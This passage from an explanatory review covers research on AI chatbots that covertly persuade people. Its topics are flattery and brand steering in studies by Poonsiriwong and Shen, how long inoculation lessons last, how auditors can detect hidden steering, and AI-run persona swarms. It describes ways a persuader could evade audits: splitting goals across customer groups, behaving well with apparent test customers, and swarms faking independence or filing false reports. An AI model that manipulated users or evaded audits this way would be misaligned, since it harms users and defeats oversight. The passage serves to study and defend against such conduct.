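The experiment tested the lesson on 749 American adults. Those who received it read about the 13 groups and practiced on three claims. Everyone then rated how believable 20 claims were on a seven-point scale, with the false claims written by GPT-4o. The lesson widened the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. The gain was 0.42 points on topics that people found unfamiliar (plausible range 0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 on familiar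 topics. Belief in true claims stayed the same. Even after the lesson, people named one of the strategies in only 4.1% of their explanations for false claims, compared with 1.3% without it.

Software can use the same list. GPT-4o-mini rated true claims about recent events 0.77 points more believable than false ones without the lesson, and 2.06 points more believable with it. But the reminder mattered. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the list of strategies without the reminder, its gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.44 because it became more doubtful of true claims but not of false ones.

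### Families of tactics in live conversations

Noticing manipulation in the middle of a helpful conversation is harder than judging a single claim. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 Americans plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. At ten fixed points, the chatbot used one of five kinds of manipulation, such as flattery or favoring a brand. GPT-4o wrote each person's messages separately, so participants saw familiar kinds of manipulation in new wording.

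| Help that participants received | Followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the five kinds beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% |
| Live warnings | 53.7% |
| Live warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the live warnings that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference. But with 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from the briefings.

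The briefings did little to help participants recognize manipulation. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. The two briefed groups flagged 10% to 11% of these messages and the group without help flagged 3.7%, but the difference was again not significant. Across all groups, people flagged only 4% of the flattering messages and went along with 77% of them. Reading a definition of flattery may not be enough for people to recognize it in a compliment about their taste in hotels.

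Another approach is to teach people about the source instead of its tactics. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a game in which players take the part of a language model and go through its training. The study had 274 people either play the game or watch a video about the history of AI, then meet a chatbot that asked for a donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or recommended hotels. Players' odds of following the chatbot's request or recommendation were 42% lower than video watchers', with a plausible range of 4% to 65%. The game also showed players examples of persuasion, so the benefit may not come only from understanding how models work. If that understanding does explain the benefit, changing tactics would not help the persuader much, just as it may not help against the general warning that Orchinik and Rand tested.

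### How long the lessons last

Inoculation against misinformation fades over time. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports five experiments with 11,759 people. Written and video lessons could remain effective for a month, while the effect of games seemed to fade faster. Exercises that strengthened people's memory of the lesson helped restore the effect.

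*Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes a study by Maertens and colleagues in which the benefit of a 15-minute game had worn off after two months, but was still intact after three months among people who took repeated tests in the meantime. The tests probably gave people practice. Regular encounters with a persuasive chatbot might also give people practice, but only if they notice the tactics, and participants in the study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues hardly ever did.

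These durations come from research on misinformation. Fan and colleagues, Poonsiriwong and colleagues, and Orchinik and Rand all tested people in the same session as the lesson or warning, so their results don't show how well people would resist an AI persuader a month later.

### Recognizing the writer

A model can switch from flattery to statistics and still keep its habits of phrasing. In the quiz experiment described earlier, Claude's conversations were more repetitive in grammar and rhetoric than those of human persuaders. A reader who knows these habits might recognize the model's writing even if they can't identify its tactics.

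How reliable this is depends on the text. Earlier research reviewed by Fan and colleagues found that overt AI-generated persuasion was fairly easy to identify, but subtle persuasion was hard to recognize. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which people rated a language model's falsehoods as more humanlike than falsehoods written by people. They also expect AI-controlled accounts to adopt the slang of whatever group they are addressing. If an AI can change its style as easily as its tactics, readers have fewer signs by which to recognize it.

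Recognizing that an AI wrote a message is also different from recognizing that the message is meant to persuade. Someone talking to a company's chatbot already knows that it is an AI, so they learn nothing new from its style. In the experiment on labeled policy messages, naming an AI as the author made no detectable difference to persuasion. But in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced persuasion.

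Style matters more when an AI pretends to be a person. If twelve supposed residents support a new casino in the same peculiar phrases, a reader has reason to doubt that they are twelve different people. But the phrases don't prove that one campaign is behind all the posts. Models from rival companies often write alike, so twelve real residents who each asked a chatbot for help might produce much the same text.

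### Comparing conversations

Suppose a persuader uses 20 tactics equally often, one per conversation, and ten people each talk to it once. The chance that all ten meet different tactics is

(20/20) · (19/20) · (18/20) · … · (11/20) ≈ 0.07

There is therefore about a 93% chance that at least two of them met the same tactic. The chance is this high because ten people form 45 pairs and, with 20 tactics, each pair has a 1 in 20 chance of a match. With 200 tactics, the chance of at least one match falls to about 20%.

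If the persuader uses one tactic more often than the others, two people are more likely to have encountered the same one. If it uses that tactic in half of all conversations, any two people have at least a 25% chance of having encountered the same tactic, however many others it uses.

Finding a single match is far from recognizing a persuasion tactic. Two friends who find that a chatbot praised them both may conclude that it is polite. Each of the ten people also has only a 37% chance of sharing a tactic with at least one of the other nine, or 4% if there are 200 tactics. They would probably need several examples of the same tactic to see a pattern, which would require a much larger pool of conversations. A thousand conversations would contain about five examples of each of 200 tactics.

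People who met the same tactic also have to describe it in the same terms. Even the two researchers who labeled replies for Smith and colleagues agreed only moderately. If two people who met the same tactic each have a 60% chance of naming it correctly, and their mistakes are independent, both will name it correctly only 36% of the time.

Comparing broader groups of tactics would be easier. If a persuader used Guo and colleagues' 13 groups equally often, there would be a 99% chance that at least two out of ten people encountered tactics from the same group. But a match would be weaker evidence, since two honest advisers could easily both appeal to authority.

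People must be willing to talk about their chatbot conversations before anyone can compare them. In a survey that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, 82% of participants considered conversations with chatbots sensitive or highly sensitive. People are less likely to compare conversations when a persuader relies more on their personal troubles. Someone who has asked about debt or a failing marriage, for example, may not want to show a friend the reply, even if they suspect the chatbot of manipulation.

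### Following the direction

An auditor can ignore tactics altogether and count what people choose. In the book-shopping experiment, people chose a sponsored book 40.7% of the time when the chatbot was hiding its steering, compared with about 20% for random choice. Suppose an auditor knows which books the company is promoting and how often people would choose them anyway. The number of conversations needed is approximately

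n = [(1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the normal rate, 0.20, and p₁ is the rate with steering, 0.407. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a test that looks only for an increase, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the steering. The formula gives 27 conversations, or slightly more without the normal approximation. The number of tactics does not appear in the formula, so a chatbot with a thousand tactics and the same effect on choices would be just as easy to detect.

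An auditor will usually know less than this, and the persuader may not steer everyone. The same kind of calculation gives the cost of each difficulty:

| Situation | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| Auditor knows the promoted books and the normal rate | 27 |
| Auditor must test 100 possible sets of promoted books | 70 |
| Auditor must measure the normal rate with a chatbot that doesn't steer | 60 with each chatbot |
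| Chatbot steers only half of its customers | 102 |
| Chatbot steers only 2% of its customers | About 58,000 |

Testing 100 possibilities adds little to the number of conversations an auditor needs. The auditor has to set a much stricter threshold to avoid false alarms from so many tests, but a doubled rate soon passes it. The possibilities in this example are broad and may overlap, such as books from one publisher or books above a certain price, and people would normally choose each a fifth of the time. Finding a single promoted product is harder. If people normally choose each of 100 products 1% of the time and the chatbot doubles the rate for one of them, the auditor needs about 2,000 conversations to find it.

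Establishing the normal rate is a bigger problem in practice. The researchers in the book study chose the sponsored titles at random, so they knew what to expect without steering. But a company might promote a product that is already popular, or a chatbot might recommend it often because it is good. Sometimes the auditor can check the product itself. One manipulation in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study praised a Paris hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than a nearby alternative. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who got warnings they could dismiss.

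The method fails completely if the effects of steering people toward different goals cancel out. Suppose a chatbot divides its customers into five equal groups and steers each group toward a different fifth of the catalog. If 40.7% of each group choose the fifth they are steered toward and the rest choose evenly among the others, each fifth gets exactly 20% of all choices. To detect the steering, the auditor has to know how the customers were grouped. 27 conversations from a single group are then enough again.

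Varying the goal from person to person is a much stronger form of personalization than varying the tactic, and many persuaders can't do it. A candidate wants everyone's vote, and a company with one product wants everyone to buy it. An online store with thousands of products could have a different goal for each customer, but so could an honest store that recommends what each customer would like.

### Measuring changes in belief

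When a persuader wants to change beliefs, observers may have no purchases to count. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) collected 1,035 conversations in which people asked a chatbot for everyday advice and rated a related belief before and after. In some conversations, the chatbot had a hidden goal. They then had GPT-4o score every conversation using prompts from four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion.

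Eight of the nine scores had no significant relationship with how much people's beliefs changed. The exception, a simple rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. A system that flags manipulative language might therefore miss the conversations that change beliefs most, even when the persuader does nothing to avoid detection.

Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the change directly, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual change. Some of that accuracy may come from the starting belief, which the models also received, since someone who begins at 5 on a 100-point scale has little room to move down. The actual change averaged 3.3 points toward the belief in question, but GPT-4o predicted 2.0 and Llama 3.1 predicted 6.1.

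Shen and colleagues conclude that audits should look at changes in belief instead of manipulative tactics. Such an audit could be quite small if people rate their beliefs before and after. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, people who saw no disclosures moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal, with a standard deviation of 25. By the usual approximation, an auditor would need about 17 people to detect a shift that large. The auditor would need about 275 people to detect a shift of 3.3 points with a standard deviation of 22, as in Shen and colleagues' data.

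These numbers hold only if beliefs would otherwise stay the same on average. But Smith and colleagues offered people topics on which those people had given some of their lowest ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise a little when people answer again. To account for this, an auditor would need a comparison group, which raises the total sample from 17 people to about 66. Ordinary chat logs contain no belief ratings, so the auditor would also have to recruit people and ask for their ratings.

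### Who has the conversations

The company that runs a chatbot is the most likely to have everyone's conversations, since each customer has only their own. The company can count recommendations and purchases, group customers by what they revealed, and look for repeated tactics. But if it ordered the chatbot to steer customers, it already knows the direction and has no reason to report it. The developer of the underlying model may be able to see conversations that pass through its own servers, but not those on a model that the company runs itself.

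An outside auditor can get around this by posing as a customer. The customer-service tests described earlier worked in much the same way, using scripted messages instead of real customers. Running 27 conversations, or even 120, costs little. The auditor can also count what the chatbot recommends, with no need to buy anything.

An auditor can use test customers to detect steering only if the chatbot treats them like its real targets. Williams and colleagues' models would have behaved well with a test customer who showed no sign of being susceptible, so the auditor would have to guess which signs matter, such as loneliness or debt, and invent test customers who show them. Logs of real conversations would make this easier, because the auditor could search them for groups of people whom the chatbot treats differently.

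A program on the user's side could also watch conversations for manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues kept the program behind their live warnings separate from the chatbot, so that the chatbot provider's incentives wouldn't affect it. Their prototype ran on a server, but they chose a model with public weights because a future version could run on the user's device and keep conversations private. The program's warnings didn't match the researchers' schedule of manipulation on about 5.7 of each person's 28 messages, mostly because it gave warnings where the researchers had planned no manipulation.

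A program that sees only one person's conversations can't detect a direction of persuasion that appears only across many people. It could, however, report just the product the chatbot recommended, so that users wouldn't have to reveal what they had told the chatbot. Reports from a few hundred volunteers would be enough for several of the tests in the table.

### Campaigns with many personas

Public influence campaigns are easier for observers to access, because anyone can read the posts. Schroeder and colleagues warn of AI "swarms", groups of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities and memories. The accounts work toward a shared goal, vary their tone and content, and adapt to how people respond. A swarm is similar to an AI assistant that varies its tactics from person to person, except that its targets see what appear to be many people.

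Platforms usually find coordinated accounts by looking for behavior too similar to be independent, such as posting the same text at the same times. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to defeat older detectors of this kind by varying their wording and posting at irregular times. They recommend constant monitoring for subtler signs of coordination, including accounts whose stories gradually converge. They also recommend testing detectors on simulated swarms, since defenders can't see how a real one makes its decisions.

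The shared goal limits how much a swarm can vary. Each account can use a different voice, but they all have to support the same candidate or attack the same court. Different voices can also serve a single tactic, such as social proof. Schroeder and colleagues describe a swarm creating the illusion that most people agree, which works better when the voices seem independent. They also expect swarms to run millions of small experiments and spread the most successful messages, which would make a swarm less varied over time.

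A shared goal is weak evidence of coordination by itself, because real movements have shared goals too. Thousands of people may suddenly post about the same hospital closure because it affects them all. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell swarms from real movements, and that swarms could learn to imitate the statistical patterns of those movements. They see detection as a way to make manipulation riskier and more expensive, not to stop all of it. They also propose stronger proof that an account belongs to a real person, with ways to keep that person anonymous.

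Their article is mostly a forecast, and past campaigns give some reason for caution about the scale it describes. When the Russian Internet Research Agency ran an operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. But Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove the limits of cost and speed that held back human-run operations.

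They want platforms to give independent researchers access to data while protecting users' privacy. They doubt that voluntary measures will be enough, because fake accounts can inflate the activity that platforms earn money from. They also suggest that users' own filters could pool anonymous reports as an early warning, but a swarm could file false reports, approving its own posts and flagging its opponents' posts.
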